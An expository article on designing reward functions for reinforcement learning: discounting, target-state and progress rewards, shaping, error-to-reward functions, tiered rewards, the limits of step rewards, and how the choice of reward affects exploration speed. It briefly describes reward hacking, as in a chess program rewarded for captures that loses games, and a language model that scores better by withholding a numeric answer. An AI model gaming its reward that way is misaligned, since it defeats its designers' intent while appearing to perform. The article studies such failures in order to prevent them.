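# Hand-designed reward functions in reinforcement learning: rewarding target states, rewarding direction, and how specifications fail

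## What a reward function does and who writes it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trying things out and receiving a score for each step. Whatever the agent acts on is its environment. The score is the reward, and the rule that computes it is the reward function. Nobody has to show the agent the correct actions, which Sutton and Barto (2018), in the standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, count as a major advantage over methods that learn from worked examples. But the designer has to put everything they want from the agent into the reward function. In many applications, a person writes that function by hand, turning an idea of the desired outcome into a formula.

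### States, actions and the return

A robot moves along a corridor of eleven cells, numbered 0 to 10. It starts in cell 0, and its charger is in cell 10. At each step it moves one cell left or right, except that a move left from cell 0 leaves it where it is. The state is the situation the agent faces at a given step, here the number of the robot's cell. The action is the move. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and in general it gives a probability to each action in each state. "Always go right" is a policy for the corridor, and so is tossing a coin in every cell to choose the direction.

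*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of Sutton and Barto's book, sets out the standard model. At time step t, the agent observes the state $S_t$ and selects an action $A_t$. One step later, it receives a reward $R_{t+1}$, which is a single number, and enters a new state $S_{t+1}$. The model is called "Markov" because it assumes that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. The state must therefore include everything from the past that matters for the future. In the corridor, the cell number is enough, but a robot whose battery could run flat on the way would also need the battery level in its state. The reward function R(s, a, s′) takes the state, the action and the next state, and returns a number.

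Many tasks break up into episodes, such as games of chess or trips through a maze. An episode ends when the agent enters a terminal state, and the next one begins afresh. Other tasks, like the control of an industrial process, run on without a natural end. In both cases the agent's training aims at the return, the sum of the rewards still to come, usually with a discount for delay:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-1} R_{t+k}$$

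Here γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1, and every reward after the end of an episode counts as zero. The next reward has a weight of 1, the one after it a weight of γ, the one after that γ², and so on. In an exercise from the chapter, the rewards −1, 2, 6, 3 and 2 add up to 12, but with γ = 0.5 the return is −1 + 1 + 1.5 + 0.375 + 0.125, which is 2. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts. The tenth reward in a sequence keeps about 39% of its weight at γ = 0.9 and about 91% at γ = 0.99. Discounting also keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end. A reward of 1 at every step forever has a return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

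Because both the environment and the policy may involve chance, the goal is to maximize the expected return, the average over the episodes that a policy would produce. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes a reward function as ranking all possible policies by their expected return. A different reward function will usually produce a different ranking, with a different policy on top. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, call a reward function perfectly aligned when it ranks outcomes, including gambles between outcomes, in the same order as the human stakeholder does. Where the two rankings differ, a better learning algorithm only finds the wrong policy more reliably.

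Sutton and Barto hypothesize that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a reward, a single number received at each step. This hypothesis has worked well in practice, but it has limits when the reward function is Markov, meaning that the reward may depend only on the current step. Abel et al. (2021) considered three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable behaviors, a partial ranking of behaviors, and a partial ranking of trajectories, which are the sequences of states and actions that an agent passes through. Markov reward functions can express many tasks of each kind, but they proved that each kind also includes tasks that no Markov reward function can express.

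### What the agent receives and what the designer decides

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, point out that artificial agents have no inborn perception of reward, so someone must program it, even for a robot in the physical world. The agent usually gets the finished program as a black box that it can query for a reward but not open. In one of their examples, an agent on a grid gets a reward of 1 for fetching coffee and bringing it to an office without stepping on any decorations. The programmer knows that this task has two stages, but the agent has to discover this from a long run of zeros and an occasional 1. Toro Icarte and colleagues propose writing the reward as a small state machine that the agent can read. In their experiments, agents with access to that structure learned from less experience, which suggests that a black-box reward hides useful information.

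Sutton and Barto treat the computation of reward as external to the agent, even when it physically happens inside a robot's body, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. This boundary marks the limit of what the agent controls, not what it knows. An agent can know exactly how its rewards are computed and still face a hard learning problem, just as a person can understand how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it.

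Besides the reward function, the designer chooses the discount factor and the rule for ending an episode. The coffee task ends, with no reward, as soon as the agent breaks a decoration, so the ending rule helps discourage breakage. In pole balancing, a classic exercise in which a cart moves along a track to keep a hinged pole upright, the designer can end the episode when the pole falls and give a reward of 1 for every step before that. The designer can also let the task continue through successive falls, give −1 for each fall and 0 otherwise, and apply a discount. Under both arrangements, the agent gets the highest return by keeping the pole up for as long as possible. A reward function without the discount factor and the ending rule does not determine what the agent should do, but researchers often leave these details out. Knox and colleagues closely examined ten papers on autonomous driving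 and found only one that fully described its reward function, discount factor, ending conditions and length of time step. They had to write to the authors about the other nine.

In research, whoever builds the simulated environment often writes the reward function. *RDA* (2026) describes the official reward functions of ManiSkill, a benchmark for robot manipulation, as typically combining distance terms with bonuses for success. Those of HumanoidBench, for simulated humanoid robots, add up components such as object tracking, penalties for poor balance and nearness to the goal. Language models have also started to write reward functions. *$R^2E$* (2026) compares several systems that use them, including Eureka, which generates batches of candidate functions from a task description and then refines the best one. Both papers still use the experts' functions as a baseline.

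People without AI expertise may be able to write reward functions, at least for small problems. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) asked such people to specify what a system should do in simple tasks, using either a goal (a partial description of the desired end state) or rewards. The participants strongly preferred goals, but they specified and interpreted rewards about as accurately as goals. The tasks were deterministic and the interfaces simple, so the result is weak evidence about harder problems such as driving in traffic.

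Designers can also train a reward model on human judgments instead of writing a formula. People say which of two behaviors or answers they prefer, and the model learns to give the preferred one a higher score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this method through early work by Christiano and colleagues in 2017 on Atari games and simulated robots. A learned reward function spares the designer the work of finding a formula, but its criterion is spread over the model's parameters and cannot be inspected term by term as a hand-written function can.

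### Target states and directions

A designer who writes a reward function by hand can reward either a state or a change. A target-state reward is given for being in, or arriving at, a state the designer has specified as desired. A directional reward is given for change in a desired direction. It can be a progress reward, given for getting closer to a known target, or an open-ended reward, given for increasing a quantity that has no stated target level.

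Sutton and Barto give examples of most of these kinds of reward. A chess program gets +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else, which is a target-state reward with a penalty for the opposite result. An agent in a maze gets −1 for every step before it escapes, which also encourages it to reach a target state, but by penalizing each step spent outside it. A walking robot gets a reward in proportion to its forward motion at each step, and a bioreactor, a vat in which bacteria make a useful chemical, gets a reward that measures the current rate of production. The last two rewards are open-ended because no distance or amount of output counts as enough.

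Published reward functions for driving include all of these forms, and the slides by Knox show several side by side. Isele and colleagues (2018) gave a car +1 for reaching its destination beyond an intersection. Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2017), using the CARLA simulator, rewarded each change in distance along the shortest path to the goal. Min and colleagues (2019) rewarded speed itself with the formula (v − 40)/40, where v is in kilometers per hour, so the reward rises from 0 at 40 to 1 at 80, the top of the allowed range. All three reward functions also had other terms, such as a penalty of 10 for a collision in the first and third. The names "target-state" and "directional" therefore apply most naturally to individual terms, and one reward function can contain both.

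For the corridor, a target-state reward takes one line:

$$R(s, a, s') = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s' = 10 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A progress reward needs a measure of how far the robot still has to go. Let d(s) = 10 − s be the number of cells between the robot and the charger. The designer then pays for the reduction in that distance:

$$R(s, a, s') = d(s) - d(s') = s' - s$$

A step toward the charger earns a reward of 1, a step away earns −1, and a push against the wall in cell 0 earns 0. With either formula, the episode ends when the robot reaches cell 10. To write either one, the designer must know where the charger is. Outside a corridor, the designer would also have to decide how to measure distance and how close to the charger is close enough.

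The target-state formula is an example of a sparse reward, one that is zero on almost every step. The progress formula is dense, meaning that it gives the agent information on most steps. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning environments, makes a similar distinction, classifying distance- and progress-based signals as dense and a win-or-loss signal at the end of a long episode as sparse. But a target-state reward can also be dense. A designer who gives a reward of 1 for every step on which the pole stays up is rewarding a target state, and the agent receives that reward on nearly every step.

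### True reward and shaping reward

Designers also include reward terms for different reasons. The true reward is the part of a reward function that measures what the designer wants achieved. A shaping reward is an extra that the designer adds to guide learning, and it measures no success of its own. In the usual formal treatment, as Knox and colleagues give it, the agent receives the sum of the two. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, keeps them apart by notation: one reward function specifies the task, a teacher constructs another to make learning faster, and the first remains the measure of how well the agent performs. (Sutton and Barto use "shaping" in an older sense from animal training, where the trainer changes the reward by stages as the learner improves.)

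A term's formula does not determine whether it is part of the true reward or shaping. If the owner of the corridor robot wants it at the charger, the target-state formula is the true reward, and the progress formula is shaping if the designer adds it. For a walking robot, forward motion might be the whole purpose, in which case the progress formula would be the true reward. Driving rewards are harder to classify because nobody has written down the true objective. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their classification is partly subjective, but they were confident that 13 of 19 publications on autonomous driving included shaping, such as rewards for staying near the center of the lane, keeping away from other vehicles, or steering straight at all times. These behaviors often accompany good driving, but each would be bad driving in some situations. Knox and colleagues report that none of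 the eight papers with shaping that they studied in most detail explicitly separated the shaping terms from the true reward.

Sutton and Barto write that the reward should communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved." Designers should reward a chess program for winning, not for capturing pieces, because it might otherwise find a way to capture pieces but lose the game. That would be reward hacking, which means scoring highly on the written reward while doing badly by the designer's intent. Sutton and Barto would instead put knowledge about how to play in the agent's initial policy or in its initial value function, which estimates the return to expect from each state.

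Practitioners seldom follow this advice. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) explains that a reward that matches the task exactly is often 1 on success and 0 otherwise, which can be very hard for an agent to learn from. The paper also points out that Sutton and Barto depart from their own advice when they give an agent a bonus on top of the task's reward to make it explore. Sutton and Barto qualify the advice in a later chapter of their textbook. Because an agent has limited time, information and computing power, it can sometimes come closer to the designer's goal by learning to pursue a different one. They give the example of taste. Animals cannot directly assess the nutritional value of most foods, so evolution gave them a liking for certain flavors, which works well enough in surroundings like those of their ancestors.

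The advice is sounder for the true reward than for all the reward an agent receives in training. Knox and colleagues allow for shaping, but they ask designers to define the true reward separately, choose a shaping method with some guarantee that it will not harm learning, and report the true return alongside the shaped one.

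## Turning a desired state into a number

In the corridor, the designer can identify the desired state by checking whether the robot is in cell 10. Most desired states are harder to specify. The designer has to choose measurable features, decide how far each can be from its desired value before the reward starts to fall, choose how fast it falls after that, and combine the results into one number.

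### Features, tolerances and distances

Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, faced these choices for a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. Experimenters want the plasma to have a particular shape, position and electric current, so the desired state lists positions for 32 points on the plasma's boundary and a value for the current. In most tasks, these targets change over time. In one, the plasma has to stretch, shift vertically and later become rounder again. The error in each feature is the difference between the desired value and the value in the simulator.

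A reward function can use features that the agent does not observe. The agent in this system receives 92 sensor measurements, mostly of magnetic fields and coil currents, and no direct measurement of the plasma's shape. But the reward function can use the shape because it only has to run during training, when the shape is available from the simulator. This makes it easier to score what the designer cares about instead of a measurable proxy for it.

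The designer next chooses a tolerance. *dm_control* (2020), a library of simulated control tasks, has a function for this that takes a lower and an upper bound and returns 1 inside them and 0 outside. If the designer also enters a margin, the value falls smoothly outside the bounds and reaches a chosen level at the margin's edge. This gives a dense target-state reward, which depends on how close the agent is to the target and not on which way it has just moved.

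Designers often set the width of the margin by choosing an error at which the reward should have fallen close to zero. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025), on another tokamak, sets the reward at 1 for a distance of zero and 0.1 for a distance of 8 cm. *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning* (2026) has two such scales. One factor of its reward falls to 0.1 when the plasma's stored energy is off by 200 megajoules, and another falls to 0.1 when the safety factor, which describes how the magnetic field winds around the plasma, is off by 2.0. The two scales determine how the reward weighs errors in stored energy against errors in the safety factor, although the quantities have no common unit.

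### Five functions from error to reward

Let e be the error in one feature, in units the designer chooses. The table compares five common functions at errors of 0, 1 and 5. The last two columns give the extra reward for an improvement far from the target and for a small improvement very close to it.

| Reward | e = 0 | e = 1 | e = 5 | Gain from 5 to 4 | Gain from 0.1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
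| Yes/no test: 1 if e is at most 1, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative distance: $-\lvert e\rvert$ | 0 | −1 | −5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Squared error: $-e^2$ | 0 | −1 | −25 | 9 | 0.01 |
| $\exp(-e^2/\sigma)$ with σ = 1 | 1 | 0.37 | $1.4\times10^{-11}$ | $1.1\times10^{-7}$ | 0.01 |
| $1/(1+e^2)$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.038 | 0.020 | 0.01 |

The reward from the yes/no test changes only at the edge of the tolerated range. An agent that reduces its error from 5 to 4 gets no reward for it, so it has to reach the range by chance before it can learn anything from the reward. The reward is also the same everywhere inside the range, which is fine if the designer doesn't care whether the error is 0 or 1.

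Negative distance gives the same guidance everywhere, but it has no lower limit, so a few huge errors can dominate training. *Do Math Reasoning LLMs Help Predict the Impact of Public Transit Events?* (2025), which trains language models to predict how long transit incidents will last, rejects it as numerically unstable for this reason. The study keeps it only for comparison with two bounded rewards, a yes/no test and a score that falls from 1 at zero error to 0 at a tolerance δ. Both bounded rewards give 0 to every prediction that misses by more than δ, so they provide no guidance beyond that point. The unbounded reward treats an answer without a readable number as an error of δ, so a model can score better by giving no number when its prediction would miss by more than δ.

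With squared error, the reward changes quickly far from the target and slowly close to it. Removing the last tenth of a unit of error raises the reward by only 0.01, compared with 0.1 under negative distance, so a small penalty or a little noise can outweigh the gain. *Steady-State Error Compensation for Reinforcement Learning with Quadratic Rewards* (Wang, Zheng and Lin, 2024) reports that squared-error rewards often leave a significant steady-state error, meaning the system settles near the target without reaching it. Absolute error reduces this problem but tends to cause abrupt changes in some of the system's other variables.

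The learning algorithm also affects how closely a system holds its target. *PC-Gym* (2024), a collection of simulated chemical processes, used a reward based on squared error to train three algorithms to hold a concentration at 0.85, then 0.90, then 0.87. PPO settled slightly off the first and third levels, while the other two followed the targets more closely.

Near the target, both bell-shaped functions in the table are almost equal to 1 − e², so they are flat there, like squared error. Farther away, they differ. At an error of 5, exp(−e²/σ) with σ = 1 is almost 0, while 1/(1 + e²) still rises by 0.02 when the error falls to 4. Increasing σ to 25 widens the first curve, so the same move raises the reward by 0.16, but removing the last tenth of a unit of error then adds only 0.0004.

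The reward for the DIII-D tokamak avoids part of this conflict. For a distance Δ in centimeters, it works out to

$$f(\Delta) = \frac{2}{1 + 19^{\Delta/8}}$$

This function stays between 0 and 1, like the bell curves, but it is steepest at the target. Removing the last millimeter of error raises the reward by 0.018. A bell curve exp(−Δ²/σ) that also fell to 0.1 at 8 cm would give about a fiftieth of that. The function still flattens out far from the target, and it is below 0.006 at 16 cm, where the designers end the episode.

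Tracey and colleagues use a function from the same family. They say the difficulty is finding a reward that is both learnable and strict enough to produce accurate control. They tried using a narrow curve from the start, and also starting with a wide curve and narrowing it during training. Their changes to the reward and the training procedure improved the accuracy of the plasma's shape by up to 65% in simulation.

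### Combining several features

The simplest way to combine features is to add weighted terms. *Towards a Reinforcement Learning Environment Toolbox for Intelligent Electric Motor Control* (2019) offers weighted sums of absolute or squared errors, with weights that sum to 1 so that the reward stays between −1 and 0. It also offers versions shifted up by 1, because some agents learn differently from positive and negative rewards. Weights are hard to interpret when the features have different units, so *PC-Gym* first divides each variable by its range. Even with this scaling, badly chosen weights can make the wrong policy optimal.

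Addition also lets a good score on one feature make up for a bad score on another. Suppose one robot scores 1 and 0.1 on two features, and a second robot scores 0.55 on both. Adding the scores gives both robots 1.1, but multiplying them gives 0.10 for the first and 0.30 for the second, which favors the balanced result. *Learning to Get Up* (2022) multiplies its terms this way to train simulated characters to stand up.

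Tracey and colleagues and the DIII-D controller both use SmoothMax, a weighted average in which each score x has its weight multiplied by $e^{\alpha x}$. Despite the name, it is close to the minimum when α is well below zero. With α = −5 and otherwise equal weights, the first robot gets 0.11 and the second 0.55. An agent then gains most by improving its worst feature, but it gets little reward for improving the others. Products have the same drawback. While one score is stuck at 0.01, raising the other from 0.5 to 1 adds 0.005 to the product, compared with 0.25 to the average.

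### Sorting states into tiers

Designers may find it easier to rank states than to measure distances between them. *Tiered Reward* (Zhou, Raman and colleagues, 2022) starts from such a ranking, which in the simplest case has three tiers: obstacles, background states and goals. Reaching an obstacle or a goal ends the episode. *Tiered Reward* shows that giving obstacles the lowest reward and goals the highest is not enough.

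Their example is a small grid with a goal, a lava cell and a discount factor of 0.9. The reward is −1 for lava, −0.9 for an ordinary cell and 0 for the goal. If moves always succeed, an agent that is next to the lava and three moves from the goal gets a return of −1 by stepping into the lava, which ends the episode. Walking to the goal takes the agent through two more ordinary cells, for a return of −0.9 + 0.9 × (−0.9) = −1.71, so it does better by stepping into the lava.

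In the actual grid, moves sometimes slip sideways, and the best policy under this reward is dominated. One policy dominates another if, by every time step, it is at least as likely to have reached the goal and no more likely to have hit an obstacle, and it is strictly better on one of these at some step. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy dominates it. It is easy to choose a reward that leads to a dominated policy. Zhou and colleagues drew 1,000 random reward functions that ranked lava below ordinary cells and ordinary cells below the goal, and 90.5% of them led to dominated policies, though the exact share depends on how they drew the numbers.

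A Tiered Reward has to satisfy a stronger condition:

$$r_{\text{obstacle}} < \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, r_{\text{background}} < r_{\text{goal}}$$

The middle expression is the return from wandering among background states forever. In the lava example it is −9, which is worse than the lava reward of −1. Any lava reward below −9 would satisfy the condition.

Zhou and colleagues prove that every reward function of this kind leads to a Pareto-optimal policy. Delaying arrival at the goal from step t to step t + 1 changes the return by $\gamma^t\,(r_{\text{background}} - (1-\gamma)\,r_{\text{goal}})$, which is negative under the condition. Delaying arrival at an obstacle increases the return. A policy that dominated the optimal one would reach goals sooner or obstacles later, so it would have a higher return, contradicting the other policy's optimality.

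This guarantee requires the designer to know which states belong to which tier, but not the environment's transition probabilities. It does not settle trade-offs. If one policy is 5% more likely to reach the goal but also 8% more likely to hit an obstacle, neither dominates the other, and the exact reward values determine which has the higher return.

Designers can add tiers for subgoals, provided all rewards are zero or negative and each tier's reward is less than 1/(1 − γ) times the reward of the tier above. Zhou and colleagues give the top tier 0 and calculate each lower tier's reward as $r_i = r_{i+1}/(1-\gamma) - \delta$, where δ is a small constant. With γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.1, six tiers get rewards of 0, −0.1, −2.1, −42.1, −842.1 and −16,842.1. Because rewards rise exponentially from bottom to top, the agent gains by climbing quickly and not falling back.

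The exponential scale causes numerical problems in deep reinforcement learning, where designers often rescale rewards to a small range. With five tiers, γ = 0.99 and δ = 5, rescaling to between −1 and 0 leaves the top two tiers about one millionth apart. Zhou and colleagues reduced γ to 0.5 in their experiments with image inputs to limit this effect, although a reward ten steps away then keeps only about a thousandth of its weight. Agents with three tiers learned faster than agents with a simple penalty for each step. Adding more tiers often sped up learning further, but in one of the three environments, using more than five slowed it.

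### What a reward for single steps cannot express

All of these functions score one step at a time, which is not enough for some tasks. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two states and two actions, where the designer accepts only policies that choose a different action in each state. A robot that alternates between rooms A and B, either playing a tone or staying silent in each, would face this task if the designer wanted a tone in exactly one room, either one.

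For a tone in A alone to beat constant silence, a tone in A must earn more than silence in A, and the same holds for B. But then playing the tone in both rooms earns the most, which is not what the designer wants. The argument works because the robot's choice in one room does not affect where it goes next, so the return is a sum of separate contributions from the two rooms.

Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues sampled random sets of acceptable policies in environments with a few states and actions, and in nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no matching reward function. The share of sets with a matching reward function fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Abel and colleagues also provide an efficient algorithm that constructs a suitable reward function or reports that none exists, but it requires a complete model of the environment. A task can also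 have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, prove exactly when a reward for single steps is enough. They start from someone's preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. A step reward, with a discount that may vary from step to step, can represent these preferences if and only if they meet five conditions:

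- Completeness: of any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: preferences never run in a circle.
- Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to the same flip between a banana and chocolate.
- Continuity: if the apple is the best of the three and the chocolate the worst, some gamble between those two is exactly as good as the banana.
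- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor from 0 to 1, which may depend on that step but not on the histories.

The two-room task violates the last condition. Silence in B is better after a tone in A, but a tone in B is better after silence in A. What happens in A therefore reverses the ranking of the options in B, and multiplying by a factor from 0 to 1 can shrink or erase a difference but not reverse it. Goals with a hard limit, such as going as fast as possible while keeping average harm below some level, can violate independence. An option that exceeds the limit on its own may satisfy it when mixed with a safer one, so mixing can change which option is better.

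Adding memory to the state solves the two-room problem. If the state includes the robot's last action as well as the room, the designer can give a reward of 1 whenever the new action differs from the last one. The robot then gets the most reward by alternating, which puts the tone in exactly one room. Bowling and colleagues describe a similar remedy for aversion to risk. In their example, an agent receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses 0 or 1. If the designer cares enough about a steady total, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. It can do this only if the state records the first result.

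*Rewarding Behaviors* automates the repair. The designer writes conditions about the past in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order in time, and an algorithm adds the information needed to evaluate them to the state. The reward machines of Toro Icarte and colleagues likewise track whether an agent has already fetched the coffee. In control problems, a running sum of past errors can provide enough memory. Wang and colleagues added such a term to a squared-error reward, which reduced steady-state error in models of cruise control and lane changing without causing large spikes. Tracey and colleagues instead gave the agent the accumulated error as an observation.

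Memory makes learning harder in another way, because each added yes/no fact can double the number of states. The agent also has to observe the memory, or situations that look identical to the agent will earn different rewards.

Designers can also judge whole trajectories. *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (Yu, Wu and Ke, 2026) uses pass-fail tests to define success and numerical tests to guide learning. Its method compares trajectories by their test results, learns a return function from the comparisons, and then fits step rewards whose sums match those returns. The method matched or outperformed handwritten rewards on a standard set of simulated control tasks. But each fitted reward still depends on a single step, so without memory in the state, the rewards could not add up to the right totals for the two-room task.

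## Rewarding arrival at a target state

A designer who only wants the robot to reach its charger can express this in two ways. An arrival reward, the corridor's target-state formula, gives 1 for reaching cell 10 and 0 otherwise. A step penalty, like the one in Sutton and Barto's maze, subtracts 1 for every step until the robot arrives and the episode ends. *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information* (Koenig, 1997) calls these the goal-reward and action-penalty representations. Much early research dealt only with tasks in which the agent has to reach one situation as soon as possible, which *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains* calls "goals of achievement."

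### The value of a distant target

Suppose the robot is d steps from the charger and takes the shortest path. Under the arrival reward, the first d − 1 steps earn nothing and the last earns 1, so the return is $\gamma^{d-1}$. Under the step penalty without discounting, the robot loses 1 on each of d steps, for a return of −d. With discounting, the penalties add up to

$$-(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{d-1}) = -\frac{1-\gamma^d}{1-\gamma}$$

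The table gives these returns for γ = 0.9, along with the loss from wasting one step.

| Reward | Return at d = 10 | Return at d = 50 | Loss from one wasted step at d = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival reward, discounted | 0.387 | 0.006 | 0.0006 |
| Step penalty, discounted | −6.5 | −9.9 | 0.005 |
| Step penalty, undiscounted | −10 | −50 | 1 |

The arrival reward needs a discount. Without one, every path that reaches the charger has a return of 1, so the reward does not favor a path of ten steps over one of a thousand.

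With the same discount factor, the discounted arrival reward and the discounted step penalty rank all policies in the same order, provided that episodes end only at the target. If the robot arrives after $T$ steps, its return is $\gamma^{T-1}$ under the arrival reward and $(\gamma \cdot \gamma^{T-1} - 1)/(1 - \gamma)$ under the penalty. The second return is an increasing linear function of the first, so the same relation holds between their averages over chance outcomes. An agent can still learn much faster with one reward function than with the other.

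### How long the first arrival takes

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, it moves this estimate toward the reward received plus γ times the highest estimate in the next state. If all estimates start at 0 and the designer uses an arrival reward, they stay at 0 until the first arrival. Until then, the agent has no basis for choosing between actions, so it acts at random.

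In the corridor, this is a minor problem. A random walk that always moves right from cell 0 takes 2k + 1 steps on average to get from cell k to cell k + 1 for the first time. The robot therefore needs 1 + 3 + ... + 19 = 100 steps on average to reach the charger, which is 10 cells away. If the charger were 50 cells away, the robot would need 2,500 steps on average.

The robot needs far more steps if every move left sends it back to cell 0. It then has to choose right ten times in a row, which takes 2,046 steps on average. For a charger 50 cells away, the average is over 2 × 10¹⁵. Koenig recommends testing algorithms on such "reset state spaces" because methods that can do very badly elsewhere still do well on grids and sliding-tile puzzles.

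Whitehead proved in 1991 that the search for a goal can take a number of steps exponential in the number of states. In *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, Koenig and Simmons (1996) showed that a simple change to the reward or the initial estimates avoids this.

With step penalties and initial estimates of 0, the agent learns from its first move, and the penalties steer it away from actions it has already tried. Suppose the robot moves from cell 0 to cell 1, which lowers its estimate for that action to −1. If it then goes back, its estimate for moving left from cell 1 also falls to −1. The next time it is in cell 1, its estimate for moving right is still 0, so it goes on to cell 2.

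Koenig and Simmons prove that in a deterministic environment with n states, this agent reaches the goal within a number of steps proportional to n³, provided that it can always still reach the goal and the number of actions grows no faster than n². Their earlier workshop paper, *Exploration with and without a Map* (1993), shows why no algorithm that starts without knowing the effects of its actions can improve on this order of growth in general. In their example, each state has actions leading to every earlier state and one leading to the next. An agent that happens to try all the backward actions first needs at least (n³ − n)/6 steps. Remembering a map doesn't help in this example, but in another it reduces the worst case from the order of n³ to n².

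The arrival reward has the same n³ bound if the estimates start at 1 instead of 0. Koenig's proof converts each estimate q into $-1 - \log_\gamma q$, which turns 0.387 into −10 and 1 into −1. The conversion preserves the order of the estimates, so the agent makes the same choices as it would under undiscounted step penalties. An estimate of 0 would become minus infinity, as if every action led infinitely far from the charger. The exponential search time therefore comes from combining an arrival reward with pessimistic initial estimates.

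These bounds cover only the time to the first arrival, and they describe worst cases. Random exploration often works well in practice, and *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL* (2023) offers an explanation. In many common environments, an agent can estimate the returns of a random policy and then find good actions by looking only a few steps ahead. In the corridor, for example, a random walker's return is higher the closer it starts to the charger, so the agent only has to move toward the neighboring cell with the higher value. The time needed grows exponentially with the number of steps the agent has to look ahead, but that number is usually much smaller than the episode length.

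### Choosing the initial estimates

Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2006), in *Reward function and initial values*, worked out how high the initial estimates need to be. Let r be the reward for an ordinary step, Q₀ the initial estimate, and α the learning rate, the fraction by which each update moves an estimate toward its new value. The first update after an ordinary step gives

$$Q_0 + \alpha(1-\gamma)\left(\frac{r}{1-\gamma} - Q_0\right)$$

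The threshold is r/(1 − γ), the return from wandering forever. If the initial estimate Q₀ is above it, actions lose value when the agent tries them, so the agent explores systematically. If Q₀ equals the threshold, the agent explores at random. If Q₀ is below it, actions gain value when the agent tries them, so the agent repeats them, which Matignon and colleagues call "moving round in circles". At γ = 0.9, the threshold is 0 for the arrival reward and −10 for the step penalty, so an initial estimate of 0 equals the threshold with the arrival reward and is well above it with the step penalty. The reward for arriving must also exceed this threshold, the same condition that Tiered Reward sets for goals and background states.

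Matignon and colleagues tested the initial estimates in a 20 × 20 maze where only 60% of moves went as intended. With an arrival reward, agents whose estimates started above 0 found the goal faster in the first trials than agents whose estimates started at 0. But they kept exploring, so they took more steps in later trials, and higher initial estimates made this worse. Matignon and colleagues report no results for estimates that started below 0, because those agents took too long to reach the goal.

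In the same maze, initial estimates that were slightly higher near the goal made learning much faster. Experience gradually overwrites these estimates, so wrong ones do little lasting harm. A permanent reward of minus the squared distance to the goal was riskier because it drew the agent into dead ends close to the goal, and after a few trials the agent seldom got out.

Another problem is that a run of bad luck can push the estimate for a good action so low that the agent stops trying it. Lim and DeJong (2005), in *Towards Finite-Sample Convergence of Direct Reinforcement Learning*, prove that high initial estimates and a small enough constant learning rate make it unlikely that an estimate falls far below the true value. One of their test tasks had an easy target worth a tenth as much as a harder one. Agents with low initial estimates settled on the easy target and took longer to learn the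 right policy than an agent acting at random. Agents with high initial estimates learned exponentially faster. In another task, with only one target, low but nonzero initial estimates worked better than high ones.

### Why equally correct rewards differ in learning speed

Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, call a reward function correct if it makes the designer's intended policy optimal. For a small grid with a goal and a lava cell, they generated about 10 million random reward functions, of which 5,000 were correct. They trained a Q-learning agent on each correct function for 10,000 steps and counted how often its preferred action was the intended one. The counts varied widely, although all 5,000 functions had the same optimal policy.

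Two properties helped explain the differences. The action gap is the difference in return between the best and second-best actions, and a larger gap makes the right choice easier to recognize from imperfect estimates. The subjective discount is the lowest discount factor that leaves the optimal policy unchanged. If it is low, the agent can find the right action without looking far ahead.

Sowerby and colleagues compared the arrival reward and the step penalty on a corridor of 60 cells with γ = 0.95. At the far end, the agent has to distinguish a step toward the goal from a wasted move. The wasted move lowers the return by 0.0485 under the step penalty but only 0.0024 under the arrival reward. Combining the two, with −1 for each step and +1 at the goal, increases the difference slightly, to 0.0509. In training, the agent learned faster with the step penalty or the combined reward than with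 the arrival reward alone.

These action gaps depend on limiting every reward to between −1 and 1. An arrival reward of 20 would produce about the same gap as the step penalty. But the agent would still receive only zeros before its first arrival, so a bigger reward would not help it find the goal. The initial estimates matter more until the agent begins to reach the goal, after which the action gap matters more.

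Sowerby and colleagues can compute a reward function with a large action gap and a low subjective discount if they have the intended policy and a complete model of the environment. On the lava grid, the computed rewards led to 88,364 correct choices in 100,000 steps, compared with 83,666 for the usual rewards. Agents learned fastest at an intermediate subjective discount rather than the lowest possible one.

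Another experiment rewarded subgoals at every third cell of the corridor. When every subgoal had the same reward of −0.7, compared with −1 for ordinary cells, the agent learned more slowly than with no subgoals. Rewards that rose toward the goal made learning faster. Among dense rewards, one with an action gap near 0 did much worse than one computed to have a large gap. A designer who doesn't already know the right policy can't run this computation, but the results are a reason to choose intermediate rewards carefully.

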